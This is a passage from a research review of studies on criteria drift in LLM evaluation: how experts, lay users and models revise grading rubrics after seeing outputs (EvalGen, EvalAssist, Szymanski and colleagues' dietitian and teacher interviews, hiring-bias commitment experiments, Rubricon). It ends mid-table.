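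Some mismatches between grades and checks come from mistakes rather than drift. A person may misjudge an output's length, for example, without changing the standard. Five participants distrusted their own grades on criteria that a program can apply more reliably, such as word count.

At the end of each session, participants rated their agreement that the checks aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, an average of 3.8. In their April 2024 preprint, Shankar and colleagues attributed low ratings mainly to people being unsure of their own criteria, but they left that explanation out of the published version. The ratings offer little support for it, or for drift as the main reason for dissatisfaction. The five participants who showed both kinds of drift averaged 4.0, and the other four averaged 3.5. The five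 who sounded unsure while grading, saying things like "I guess", averaged 3.6, and the rest averaged 4.0. With so few people, these differences mean almost nothing.

### Can people settle criteria beforehand?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine evaluation criteria completely before judging outputs. If "completely" means that a rubric must anticipate every fault, the claim is almost certainly true, and one could have predicted it from Sadler's argument about preset lists without a user study. But a rubric that misses a rare fault can still rank two systems correctly.

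A more useful claim would be that people can't prepare a rubric good enough to leave unchanged. The study doesn't test this, because no participant spent the session preparing a careful rubric or graded under a locked one. A group with locked criteria could have shown whether people grade less well when they aren't allowed to revise, or only wish for a few changes that would hardly affect the results.

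The sample was also small and not random. Even with random selection, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 27% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). The nine practitioners had answered a post about the difficulty of validating evaluations, so they may have been more inclined than most to question their criteria.

The supplied task may have increased drift, because participants had no users to think about and no history with the product. Someone who had run a tweet-tagging service for a year would probably have already decided what to do about "#Nike". But a real service would produce stranger outputs than those in a sample of 100, and its owner would have more reason to care about them.

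Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading time would have settled the criteria, but their doubt is hard to check. They list which participants changed their criteria but not how many changes each one made or when, so readers can't tell whether drift was slowing by the end of a session. They also note that people who graded first still refined their criteria later. But only two people graded first, and only one of them is among the five whose criteria changed in both ways.

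The study does provide good evidence for the narrower claim that experienced developers who start from quickly chosen criteria often want to change them within 40 minutes, both by adding criteria and by reinterpreting old ones. It is less certain whether the changes depended on the particular outputs, because the participants who kept the original prompt all worked from the same tweets and model. A second group with outputs from another model could have shown whether people would still have relaxed the proper-noun rule.

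Later work sometimes states the finding more strongly than Shankar and colleagues did. They wrote that some criteria "appear dependent" on the outputs people saw. *RubricCraft* (2026), which describes a method for deriving criteria from differences between a model's attempts at a task, cites them as reporting that some criteria "exist only relative to the outputs observed".

### What people edited in EvalAssist

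In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, IBM researchers Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the edits people make to their criteria. Fifteen IBM employees, including engineers, data scientists and research scientists, used EvalAssist, a tool in which a person writes a criterion, a language model judges some outputs by it, and the person compares the model's verdicts with their own. They worked on three tasks: choosing good summaries of a news article, checking whether answers about company travel policy were faithful to a document, and judging whether an invitation to a holiday party was inclusive.

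Each participant did every task twice. In direct scoring, the judge placed each output on a scale the participant had defined, such as "Yes" and "No". In pairwise comparison, the judge compared the outputs two at a time and ranked them by how often they won. Participants could stop whenever they were satisfied with their criteria.

Participants often made a criterion more specific or reworded it slightly, and some switched to a different judge model. The table gives examples of edits to the criteria and scales.

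| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | The email mentions different cultures and holidays | It also uses terms such as "holiday" and "festive" |
| More general | Inclusive of all cultures, backgrounds and genders | Inclusive of all cultures and backgrounds |
| Fewer scale levels | Absolutely, Somewhat, No | Yes, No |
| More scale levels | Yes, No | Excellent, Good, Average, Poor |
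| Exclusion added | The summary is accurate and concise | It also contains no made-up data |
| Instruction to the judge | The summary reflects the article's key points | The judge must also review each summary on its own |

Not all of these edits are criteria drift. Telling the judge to review each summary separately is an attempt to make it apply the same standard properly, although the instruction contradicts the method in pairwise comparison. Banning made-up data may only spell out what the participant already meant by "accurate". But removing gender from the definition of inclusiveness drops a requirement, even though the change looks like simple trimming.

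One participant kept the same three-part definition of a good answer throughout a task but changed the judge model, the number of scale levels and the meaning of each level. Comparing only the definitions would not have revealed these changes.

Participants sometimes reworded their criteria because the judge was unreliable. EvalAssist reran each judgment with the options in a different order and showed a warning if the verdict changed. The verdict changed in 35% of evaluations, and one participant responded by simplifying and rephrasing the criteria. Such edits are better evidence of how the judge behaves than of what the participant wanted.

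A few participants changed their own expected verdicts partway through to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanations. One said the judge had applied the participant's own criterion more accurately and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. If so, the change corrected a mistake. But people may also defer to a fluent explanation that is wrong, so agreement between a person and a judge can rise just because the person deferred. The study had no independent set of correct verdicts to check against.

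Ashktorab and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, as participants tended to make their criteria increasingly specific to the example in front of them. One criterion required a good summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date. That might work for the article being summarized, which was about the sale of a costume from *Gone with the Wind*, but not for others. The researchers recommend showing people several articles while they write criteria. They didn't measure how the finished criteria performed on a larger set of outputs, so the amount of overfitting is unknown.

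The participants also disagreed with one another, even though they worked with the same material. Some thought an inclusive invitation should mention as many holidays as possible, and others thought it shouldn't mention any particular culture. An invitation that lists Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali meets only the first criterion. One participant thought inclusiveness was partly about money and required gifts to cost no more than $40. The participants disagreed about what "inclusive" means, and further grading might have clarified each person's criterion without bringing them closer to agreement.

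### Direct scoring compared with pairwise comparison

Participants ran significantly more evaluations with direct scoring than with pairwise comparison (p = 0.003), by an average of 0.72. But they ran only 131 evaluations across 90 tasks (15 people doing six each), so if they ran at least one per task, only 41 were repeats. If the 0.72 is a difference per task, they ran roughly 82 evaluations with direct scoring and 49 with pairwise comparison, which means nearly all the repeats came from direct scoring.

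Direct scoring gives people more to adjust, because they have to define every level of a scale, whereas a pairwise criterion can be a single sentence. This difference therefore doesn't show that direct scoring makes people's standards less stable. EvalAssist also showed the judge's explanations beside the results in direct scoring but hid them behind a click in pairwise comparison. Participants rated explanations as more helpful in direct scoring, and some used them to refine their criteria, so the screen layout could account for part of the difference. A later study of domain experts, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), reports that edits remained minor where people couldn't immediately see how a change affected the judge's scores.

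Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that people and judges agreed more under direct scoring. But the only difference in agreement they report is between tasks, and it is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Trust in the judge didn't differ significantly between the two methods. Seven participants preferred direct scoring, mostly for the control it gave them, and four preferred pairwise comparison. The other four said it depended on the task or wanted to use both.

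Like the EvalGen study, Ashktorab and colleagues' study of EvalAssist reports no criteria that participants wrote before seeing outputs, and no group that had to keep its first version. This limits what either study can show about drift. All the EvalAssist participants worked for one company, and some had used the tool before.

### Writing criteria before seeing any outputs

An earlier IBM tool, EvaluLLM, did make people write criteria first. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners experienced in evaluating models as they used EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing news headlines. Participants described what they wanted in a blank text box, and the tool then generated headlines and judged them. One participant struggled to define criteria without seeing any headlines. Another said it was hard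 to express criteria in a way the model would understand, and that it could also be hard "in your own mind" to work out what makes a title good.

The second difficulty is the one that matters for criteria drift, because better wording can't fix a standard that the evaluator hasn't worked out yet. But these are remarks by two people, and Pan and colleagues didn't compare what participants wrote before and after seeing the headlines. Pan and colleagues also found that people tended to start with objective qualities such as accuracy and consider style later. Additions about style may therefore partly reflect this order, and some might appear if an evaluator had more time before seeing any outputs.

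### Older models

The models in these studies are now several generations old. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the outputs that EvalGen's participants graded, and the judges in EvalAssist were Mixtral 8x7B, two versions of Llama 3 and Prometheus 8x7B. Some of the faults participants noticed were failures to follow simple instructions, such as including hashtags when told to leave them out. Current models make such mistakes much less often, so people grading their outputs would probably find fewer obvious faults to add criteria for. With better judges, people should also make fewer edits just to get a criterion interpreted correctly. But they would still have to decide whether "Nike" is acceptable when the tweet says "#Nike", or whether an inclusive invitation should mention Christmas.

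## Interviews before and after viewing: dietitians, teachers, lay users and models

Szymanski and colleagues had 20 people and five language models write criteria from a prompt alone, then gave them three answers to the prompt and asked them to revise or extend their criteria. The study therefore recorded what people wrote before seeing any outputs, which the EvalGen and EvalAssist studies did not.

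### How the interviews worked

The 20 participants were ten experts (five registered dietitians and five licensed maths teachers) and ten lay users (five who had received nutrition advice and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant). The dietitians averaged 12 years of experience and the teachers eight. None of the experts and only one of the lay users had written criteria for a language model before.

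The researchers wrote three prompts for each domain. In the nutrition prompts, someone managing their blood sugar asked whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal was a good choice, a woman with Crohn's disease asked what to eat, and a 230-pound man asked which diets to consider for losing weight. In the maths prompts, a student wanted hints for an equation with fractions, feedback on a wrong solution to a problem about two cars, and help with the quadratic formula.

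Each interview lasted 90 minutes. For each prompt, participants spent about 10 minutes writing a priori criteria. They then spent about 15 minutes reading answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, noting what they liked, disliked or would change, and refining their criteria or adding new ones. Everyone in a domain read the same answers, but the researchers counterbalanced the order of the prompts across participants and shuffled the answers. This keeps any order effect, which the belief-adjustment model predicts, from influencing everyone in the same way.

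GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the same two steps. Three of these models had also generated the answers. Three researchers then sorted all the criteria into themes.

*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the study, with eight lay users and GPT-4o as the only model. This preprint gives many examples of criteria, but it differs from the final version in ways that affect how much readers can trust the counts.

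### What experts, lay users and models asked for

The table paraphrases criteria from the final version.

| Prompt | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar and its possible effects |
| Weight loss | Don't include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
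| Equation with fractions | Offer another approach, such as finding common denominators straight away | Go through the steps from the beginning and show where the student is | Give guidance without solving the whole problem |

Experts tended to write down what they would have told a client or student. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow the answer and use it, and asked for price comparisons, bullet points and diagrams, among other things. The models mostly turned the prompt's requests into statements.

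Some of these criteria conflict. For the cereal question, GPT-4o's criterion called for a balanced answer "without overtly favoring or disfavoring the product", whereas one dietitian wanted the answer to state that "this food is not a good choice for managing blood sugar levels". The dietitian's criterion fits the prompt better, because the question was why the cereal is a good or bad choice. The conflict over the weight-loss question is harder to resolve, because the man asked for diets to consider and a dietitian wanted some of the best-known ones left out. A rubric based only on the man's request could give a high score to an answer that this dietitian would reject.

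Experts also disagreed in ways that a count of themes can't show. The dietitian who asked for at least 10% of the US daily value for protein, which is 50 grams, was asking for at least 5 grams. Another dietitian, in the preprint, wanted breakfast suggestions with at least 8 grams per serving. Both criteria concern healthier alternatives, but a cereal with 6 grams meets only the first.

Nobody checked whether the experts' criteria were correct, and at least one was doubtful. In the car problem, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student wrote 40t = 60t, but the correct equation is 40t + 60t = 120, which gives t = 1.2 hours. One teacher wanted the answer to tell the student that they had divided when they should have subtracted. But subtracting 40t from both sides of the student's equation gives t = 0, so the mistake is in the equation.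 A judge who applied this criterion literally would fail an answer that explained the correct equation but didn't mention subtraction. Another teacher asked for an explanation of why the speeds are added together, which addresses the mistake.

The study used models from 2024 and gave them a short instruction with no examples, so the prompting may partly explain their generic criteria. There was still a gap between model-written and human-written rubrics in *RubricBench* (2026), in which Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, replacing the model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judging accuracy by an average of 27%, and giving models more computing time did not close the gap. In one example, a user wants Java code that converts any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, another database system.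 The human rubric requires the answer to state that this isn't always feasible. The model's rubric covers details such as specific libraries, and using it leads to accepting an answer that only looks complete.

*RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written rubrics match human ones most closely when the model is first shown rubrics for similar questions. This suggests that model-written rubrics differ from human ones partly because models lack information about what experts care about, which a staged workflow could supply.

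### How the counts changed

The next table gives the average number of criteria per person or model across all three prompts. Each total is the sum of the averages for each theme, which Szymanski and colleagues published in a heat map. The last column includes only new and revised criteria.

| Group | Before seeing answers | After seeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
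| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Maths teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users, maths | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Models, maths | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The themes of the dietitians' criteria changed more than the number of criteria. Criteria about "understandable output" rose from none to an average of 4.2 per dietitian, and criteria about visual formatting rose from none to 1.4. Criteria requiring the answer to ask the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Themes concerning clarity, format and tone together accounted for 0.4 of the 22.4 criteria before viewing (about 2%) and 7.4 of the 25.6 afterwards (about 29%). Across all five dietitians, that is 2 of 112 criteria before viewing and 37 of 128 afterwards. These shares, too, are calculated from the heat map; Szymanski and colleagues did not report them.

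The teachers changed much less. By the same calculation, clarity, format and tone made up 51% of their criteria before viewing (7.4 of 14.4) and 57% afterwards (10.0 of 17.4). This is probably because explaining things clearly is much of what a maths teacher does. A teacher who asks for an explanation in manageable steps is judging the teaching as well as the writing. So the idea that experts start with content and notice presentation later fits the dietitians much better than the teachers.

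The interview questions may have exaggerated the dietitians' shift. Before viewing, the researchers asked questions such as "What specific type of information should be included?", which encourage people to think about content. After viewing, participants noted what they liked and disliked, which could easily include the layout. But the teachers answered similar questions and still wrote plenty of early criteria about clarity, so the wording can't fully explain the shift.

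### What the counts leave out

A theme's count can be lower in the second phase even if no one dropped a criterion. If a dietitian wrote three criteria about follow-up questions and was still happy with them after reading the answers, the second count for that theme would be zero. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that some themes shrank because the answers narrowed participants' focus. That may be true, but the numbers would be the same if participants had kept their earlier criteria unchanged.

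The counts also don't separate new criteria from revised ones, so the size of the final rubric is uncertain. If all 25.6 of the average dietitian's late criteria were additions and nothing was deleted, the dietitian finished with 48 criteria. If instead 22.4 of them revised the original criteria, one for each, the total was 25.6. Clarity, format and tone could therefore account for anywhere from about 16% to 30% of the finished rubric. Even 16% would be a large increase from 2%. Similarly, the lay users in nutrition, whose count fell from 19.2 to 14.0, finished with at least as many criteria as they started with unless they deleted some.

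In the preprint, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that experts and lay users "rarely changed their initial criteria" and instead added new ones within the same themes. This is the most direct statement in either version about whether people kept, refined or replaced their criteria. If that is right, the dietitians' finished rubrics would be closer to 48 criteria than to 26. But Szymanski and colleagues left the sentence out of the final version, where they describe both refinements and additions without saying how common each was.

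Some of the numbers also changed between the two versions. In the preprint, four lay users in nutrition averaged 21 criteria in each phase, or about 84 in total after viewing. The final version reports only 70 criteria after viewing from five lay users, although the details it gives for the first four match those in the preprint. Adding a person can't reduce a total, so the researchers probably changed how they counted or classified the criteria. The total after viewing also fell for lay users in maths, from about 80 criteria from four people in the preprint to 72 from five in the final version.

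| Group | Change after viewing, preprint | Change after viewing, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22 to 26 | 22.4 to 25.6 |
| Maths teachers | 14 to 19 | 14.4 to 17.4 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 21 to 21 | 19.2 to 14.0 |
| Lay users, maths | 15 to 20 | 13.4 to 14.4 |

In both versions, experts wrote more criteria after viewing than before. The lay users' results are less dependable, because in nutrition their number of criteria didn't change after viewing in the preprint but fell by about a quarter in the final version. The final version is probably more accurate, because the preprint attributes some of the dietitians' criteria to participant codes that belong to teachers. The preprint also lists a teacher with 24 years of experience where the final version lists a dietitian.

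Some reactions also never became criteria. Participants often knew they liked or disliked something in an answer but struggled to put this into a clear statement. In the preprint, Szymanski and colleagues describe some of them as acting more like evaluators than like people setting criteria. Other criteria were deliberately vague, to mark a point that people should discuss, but counting criteria gives vague and precise ones equal weight.

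### Criteria prompted by faults and by visible features

Szymanski and colleagues describe two ways the answers led to new criteria. In the first, people reacted to something wrong or missing. Experts responded mainly to errors and lay users to gaps, although experts also added criteria for missing content. One dietitian saw no allergen information and added that the answer should include it. Another read advice to "limit" a nutrient and added that such advice should come with evidence-based guidance, for example from the American Heart Association. The models did not write criteria in response to errors or gaps.

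In the second, people and models wrote criteria about features in the answers. Szymanski and colleagues call this convergence, because all the groups did it. After seeing answers that recommended staying hydrated, GPT-4o and some lay users added criteria requiring that advice. Dietitians who had seen headings and bullet points began to ask for them, and one who liked an answer's supportive tone added that answers should "always encourage patience and consistency".

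Szymanski and colleagues explain convergence with a model of belief change by the political scientist Korhan Koçak, in which people who receive the same information tend to shift their beliefs in the same direction. This is plausible for hydration, which was hard to overlook once the answers had mentioned it. It explains criteria about missing content less well, because different readers notice different gaps. After reading the maths answers, for instance, teachers and lay users both became interested in how the equations looked, but they suggested different remedies for the same weakness. One teacher wanted the quadratic formula laid out as a clear fraction, and a lay user wanted "A picture or diagram that represents the question".

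The evidence for convergence is also qualitative. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure how similar two people's rubrics were before and after viewing, and broad themes can make different criteria look alike. A stricter test would measure, for each pair of evaluators, what share of one person's criteria had a match in the other's list, first when they had seen only the prompt and again after they had seen the answers. If that share rose, the rubrics would have become more alike.

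The models' failure to respond to faults matters more than their copying of good features. Suppose all three answers give the same wrong advice. An expert may add a criterion against it, while a model that draws its criteria from those answers may add one that rewards it. The models in this study might also have been too lenient on answers that some of them had written. A current model explicitly told to look for errors and omissions would probably do better, but the study gave its models no such instructions.

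### Drift or overfitting

Szymanski and colleagues leave open whether these changes, in both people and models, are genuine drift or overfitting to the particular answers, though their examples provide some clues.

Several of the criteria people added after seeing the answers were already in the prompts. The cereal prompt includes a question about allergens, so a dietitian could have required allergen information before reading any answers. After seeing answers that solved the whole equation, teachers added criteria about giving hints, though the student had asked for hints without the solution. GPT-4o had written a criterion about this from the prompt alone. In these cases, the answers reminded people of a requirement already in the prompt, and rereading the prompt carefully might have had the same effect.

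In a similar case in the preprint, Szymanski and colleagues say that GPT-4o added a criterion about quick and easy preparation because the answers discussed quick foods. But the person asking about the cereal had said that they needed "something quick and easy in the morning". GPT-4o also started with a criterion that the answer "clearly defines what a quadratic equation is" and later changed it to require that the answer explain why the formula is useful. The new criterion replaces the old one, since an answer can meet either without meeting the other, though the researchers call the change a refinement. The new criterion also fits the prompt better, because the student had said that they weren't sure when or why to use the formula.

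Hydration is a better candidate for overfitting, since none of the nutrition prompts mentions drinking. Still, the answers may have raised something worthwhile, because one dietitian considered hydration important enough that their criterion for the Crohn's question included a formula for how much fluid the woman should drink.

The timings suggest that participants finished one prompt before starting the next. If so, the dietitians had already read three answers when they wrote a priori criteria for their second prompt, and six when they wrote them for the third. A dietitian who had discovered a lasting preference for clear, well-formatted answers should have started to ask for them in advance. But the five dietitians wrote no a priori criteria about understandable output or visual formatting for any of the three prompts, even though they wrote 28 such criteria after viewing.

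This makes the formatting criteria look like reactions to whatever was on the screen. But the dietitians may have assumed that a general request for clear writing still applied and didn't need repeating, or the question about what information to include may have led them to return to content each time. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by asking participants at the end which of their criteria applied to every prompt.

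The study has no comparison group that revised its criteria without seeing any answers. The second phase gave people another 15 minutes with the task, and most of them were new to writing criteria, so some would probably have thought of more even without seeing answers. The researchers also asked everyone to refine or add criteria, which makes it hard to tell how many people would have changed anything unprompted. They gave the models stricter instructions, telling each one to refine its criteria or create new ones without offering the option of leaving the list unchanged.

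The study also lacks a group that read different answers to the same prompts. The answers came from three models, which helps a little because participants weren't reacting to the habits of just one system, but every participant in a domain reacted to the same three.

Asking people to label the reason for each change would be useful, but the labels might not be very reliable. In *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently classified 40 proposed changes to criteria, which GPT-5 had written for a mental health chatbot, by whether each reflected a difference in meaning, goals, taste, information or expectations about how a criterion works. Their agreement was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals and between −0.09 and 0.07 for the other three, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Outsiders reading a revised criterion may therefore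 struggle to tell a clarification from a new preference. The people who made the changes would have more information, though they might not know either.

### A proposed division of labour

Szymanski and colleagues recommend a staged workflow in which each group writes criteria at the point where it has most to offer.

| Group | When | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Before seeing outputs, and again afterwards if there is enough money | Set detailed professional standards, then look for missing or wrong content |
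| Lay users | After seeing outputs, during ordinary usability testing | Judge clarity, format and tone |
| Models | Before seeing outputs | Check that the answer does everything the prompt asks, and help people word their criteria precisely |

The main reason to ask experts first is to record their professional standards before an answer can influence them. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to teachers writing a rubric before marking and software engineers agreeing on requirements before building. When the experts later read outputs, they should work slowly, noting errors and omissions, instead of choosing quickly between answers. Szymanski and colleagues expect slow reading to keep experts closer to their original standards, but they didn't compare it with fast reading.

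A team that skipped the experts' second review would save money but lose some criteria that need professional knowledge, such as the demand for evidence behind advice to "limit" a nutrient. About 71% of the criteria that the dietitians added late (18.2 of 25.6) concerned something other than clarity, format or tone, though some of these may have been small rewordings. Lay users could probably supply many of the late formatting criteria.

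The evidence for using models early is better. Their criteria tend to repeat the prompt, which is a weakness when setting a professional standard but useful for checking that no request has been overlooked. A list of the prompt's requests would have helped the teachers who added criteria about hints only after seeing full solutions. In the preprint, GPT-4o was also the only participant whose criteria covered whether an explanation suited the student's grade level.

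Szymanski and colleagues reversed their advice about models between the preprint and the final version. In the preprint, they wrote that models should mainly write criteria after seeing outputs because of the risk of overfitting. That was odd, since seeing the outputs creates the risk. In the final version, they recommend having models write criteria beforehand and warn that a model that reads flawed answers may build the flaws into its criteria.

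When to collect criteria from lay users depends mostly on cost. Companies often run usability tests anyway, so collecting criteria at the same time adds little expense. Szymanski and colleagues are also less worried about outputs influencing lay users, whose role is to react to what they read. This is reasonable for criteria about layout, but less so for health advice. Lay users added a criterion about hydration because an answer had mentioned it, and someone with relevant knowledge should check such additions before they enter the rubric.

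Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the workflow in practice and that they didn't check whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores. The study therefore shows that the dietitians' revised rubrics differed from their first ones, but not that they were better. To test this directly, judges could score a new set of answers with the original rubric, the revised rubric and one from the staged workflow. Researchers could then compare the scores with the verdicts of experts who hadn't written any of the rubrics.

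Szymanski's (2025) dissertation plan, *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise*, summarises an earlier study in which model judges agreed with experts in only 64% to 68% of comparisons between pairs of answers about nutrition and mental health. Szymanski proposes to develop the staged approach into a full framework, try it in case studies in several fields and then build a tool that alerts developers when an output needs expert review.

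Chiang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later observed four teaching experts who each spent ten minutes drafting criteria for a chatbot and then combined their lists, removing duplicates. The experts had a set of questions and model answers available while drafting, so the project had no a priori rubric to compare with the final one and did not test the recommendation to write criteria before looking.

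## Experiments on when criteria are set

The interviews by Szymanski and colleagues had no comparison group. An experiment could include one by randomly assigning people to set criteria before or after they see what they are judging. Psychologists have run such experiments on hiring and on how people judge scientific studies.

### Redefining merit

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs associated with one gender, such as police chief. Participants saw much the same strengths and weaknesses in men and women with the same credentials, but they changed their view of what the job required. For instance, they could give toughness more or less weight than communication skills, depending on which of the two a male applicant had. People who shifted their criteria this way also tended to see themselves as more objective.

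In a further experiment, some participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and they showed no measurable discrimination. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped to cause the biased decisions. If participants had favoured men because they thought the men were better qualified, fixing the criteria should have made little difference. But the samples were small and could easily have missed a remaining bias, so it is safer to conclude that commitment reduced the discrimination than that it eliminated it. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) had already reported six studies in which people who judged others by their social group justified the decision with more acceptable criteria.

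The original hiring results have not replicated well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), a team that included Uhlmann, repeated the first police chief experiment with a larger sample. This time, male evaluators favoured women overall, especially when the experimenters had prompted them to feel objective. Female evaluators showed some bias against women, but that result depended on the method of analysis.

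In the replication by Tierney and colleagues, participants who considered themselves highly objective still tended to shape the criteria around one gender, but the criteria now suited the female applicant. This only weakly supports the idea that people construct criteria to fit a favourite, because the original theory predicted a shift in the opposite direction, and a theory that allows either direction is hard to refute. Tierney and colleagues suspect that some men were trying not to look sexist, since people who had taken part in similar studies were among those who favoured women. They did not repeat the commitment experiment, which matters most for rubrics.

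### Committing to a standard first

Better evidence on commitment comes from a 2019 experiment by the psychologist Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies that compared home care with day care for young children. The studies used either random assignment or statistical matching, which compares children from similar backgrounds, and the two methods led to different conclusions. Only some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results.

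People who hadn't committed themselves tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs about child care, but this bias disappeared among those who had. The sample was large and Ebersole had preregistered the prediction, so this result is more trustworthy than the hiring experiment's.

An earlier, smaller study found that people who believed in home care but planned to use day care favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. In Ebersole's data, the same kind of participant favoured the method that supported their beliefs rather than their hopes. If the result extends to grading, evaluators who expect System A to win may bend the criteria towards it even if they don't want it to win.

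Tierney and colleagues point out that judging evidence in light of prior beliefs can be rational, since a very surprising result is some reason to doubt the method that produced it. Sadler's assessors reasoned similarly when they trusted their overall impression of a brilliant essay over its total score on the preset criteria. Committing to criteria in advance prevents people from bending them to protect a belief, but also from correcting them when they give an absurd result.

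Ebersole's participants also had an easier task than someone writing a rubric, because they only had to choose between two methods the experimenters described. The experiment shows that commitment can stop people from switching standards, but it doesn't test whether they can think of the right standards unaided.

### From applicants to outputs

Hiring resembles grading open-ended text in some ways. In both, several criteria are defensible, there is no answer key, and the evaluator can nearly always find a respectable reason for preferring one candidate. Someone who likes System B could decide that an answer about cereal must open with its verdict, just as someone who liked a male applicant could decide that a police chief must be tough.

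The hiring experiment withheld the applicant's gender, which should not have affected the decision. An evaluator who writes a rubric without seeing the outputs also misses relevant information, including faults nobody anticipated. The closest equivalent to gender is the name of the system that wrote the answer, so the hiring result supports hiding the systems' names until the criteria are final. It is weaker evidence for hiding the outputs. Even when names are hidden, regular users may recognise a system by its style.

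Favouritism between models also can't explain much of the drift in criteria in the EvalGen study, because most participants changed their criteria while grading the outputs of a single model.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to set criteria before or after reading language model outputs. A useful experiment would have all participants write a rubric from the prompt, then randomly assign each participant to revise it after rereading the prompt, reading System A's outputs, or reading System B's outputs.

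### Adding and pruning criteria with Rubricon

Researchers have run before-and-after experiments on rubrics that language models write or extend. Unlike the interviews, these experiments usually have a human reference to compare each version with. Because the reference stays the same and no person revises anything, the experiments can test whether a revised rubric matches the reference better, but not whether a person's standards changed.

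Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a procedure that starts with sample responses from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). GPT-5.1 reads the prompt and the strong responses and drafts five rubrics. The first draft is therefore not an a priori rubric. A judge model then checks every sample response against every criterion, and Rubricon calculates

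edge = share of strong responses that pass − share of weak responses that pass

Rubricon selects the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes useful criteria from the unused drafts. Second, it adds criteria for requirements in the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover. Third, it generates deliberately bad responses and adds criteria for any faults the rubric doesn't cover. Fourth, it generates a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric and looks for anything a good answer would still need. It then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive response could easily satisfy.

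Tkachenko and colleagues measured each rubric's quality by using it to rank eight new responses, one from each of eight other models, and comparing that ranking with one from an expert-written rubric. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Swapping the first and sixth responses in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight gives about 0.40. The table shows averages over four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical questions.

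| Stage | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from unused drafts added | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Missing prompt requirements added | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Faults in bad responses added | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Omissions in a "perfect" response added | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Criteria pruned | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second full round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

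In the first round, all the improvement came from examining new responses and from pruning. Rereading the prompt didn't help on average, but the drafting model had already read it closely, so there may have been little left to find. These results fit the argument that some faults are hard to anticipate before seeing them in an output.

Another comparison weakens that conclusion. Tkachenko and colleagues also pooled all the criteria from the five original drafts, and the resulting rubric of about 103 criteria reached 0.402. Pooling achieved about 60% of the gain from two full rounds of refinement and required no new responses. Writing more criteria from the same material can therefore explain a good part of the improvement, which is a reason to suspect that the extra 15 minutes mattered in the interviews with dietitians and teachers. Rubricon does slightly better with about a third as many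 criteria.

The gains also varied between benchmarks. On 656 finance and law tasks, the correlation rose from 0.421 to 0.516, with standard errors of about 0.01. On a benchmark with only 28 tasks, it rose from 0.345 to 0.424, but the standard errors were about 0.08. On everyday consumer questions, the additions in the first round raised the correlation from 0.352 to 0.376, and pruning then lowered it to 0.354.

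In one medical example, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether to take over-the-counter medicine. The first draft of the rubric correlated at 0.613 with the physicians' rubric. Rubricon added four criteria, and the correlation fell to 0.420. It then removed several criteria, including one against reassuring the user that the emergency can be managed at home, and the correlation rose to 0.925. A criterion that every response passes can't affect a ranking, so at least some of the removed criteria must have separated the responses in a way that the physicians' rubric did not.

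Rubricon removes criteria that are easy to satisfy, since they do little to separate good responses from bad ones. This pruning changes the purpose of a rubric. A physician might want to keep the criterion about false reassurance even if every current model meets it, because a response that violates it could kill someone.

The advantage also depends on knowing in advance which model is better. It is safe to assume that GPT-5.1 is better than a small Llama model, but people who compare two competing systems are usually trying to find out which is better. The next table applies the formula to the invented cereal answers, first with System A as the strong model and then with System B.

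| Criterion | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Edge if A is "strong" | Edge if B is "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in grams | 100% | 20% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
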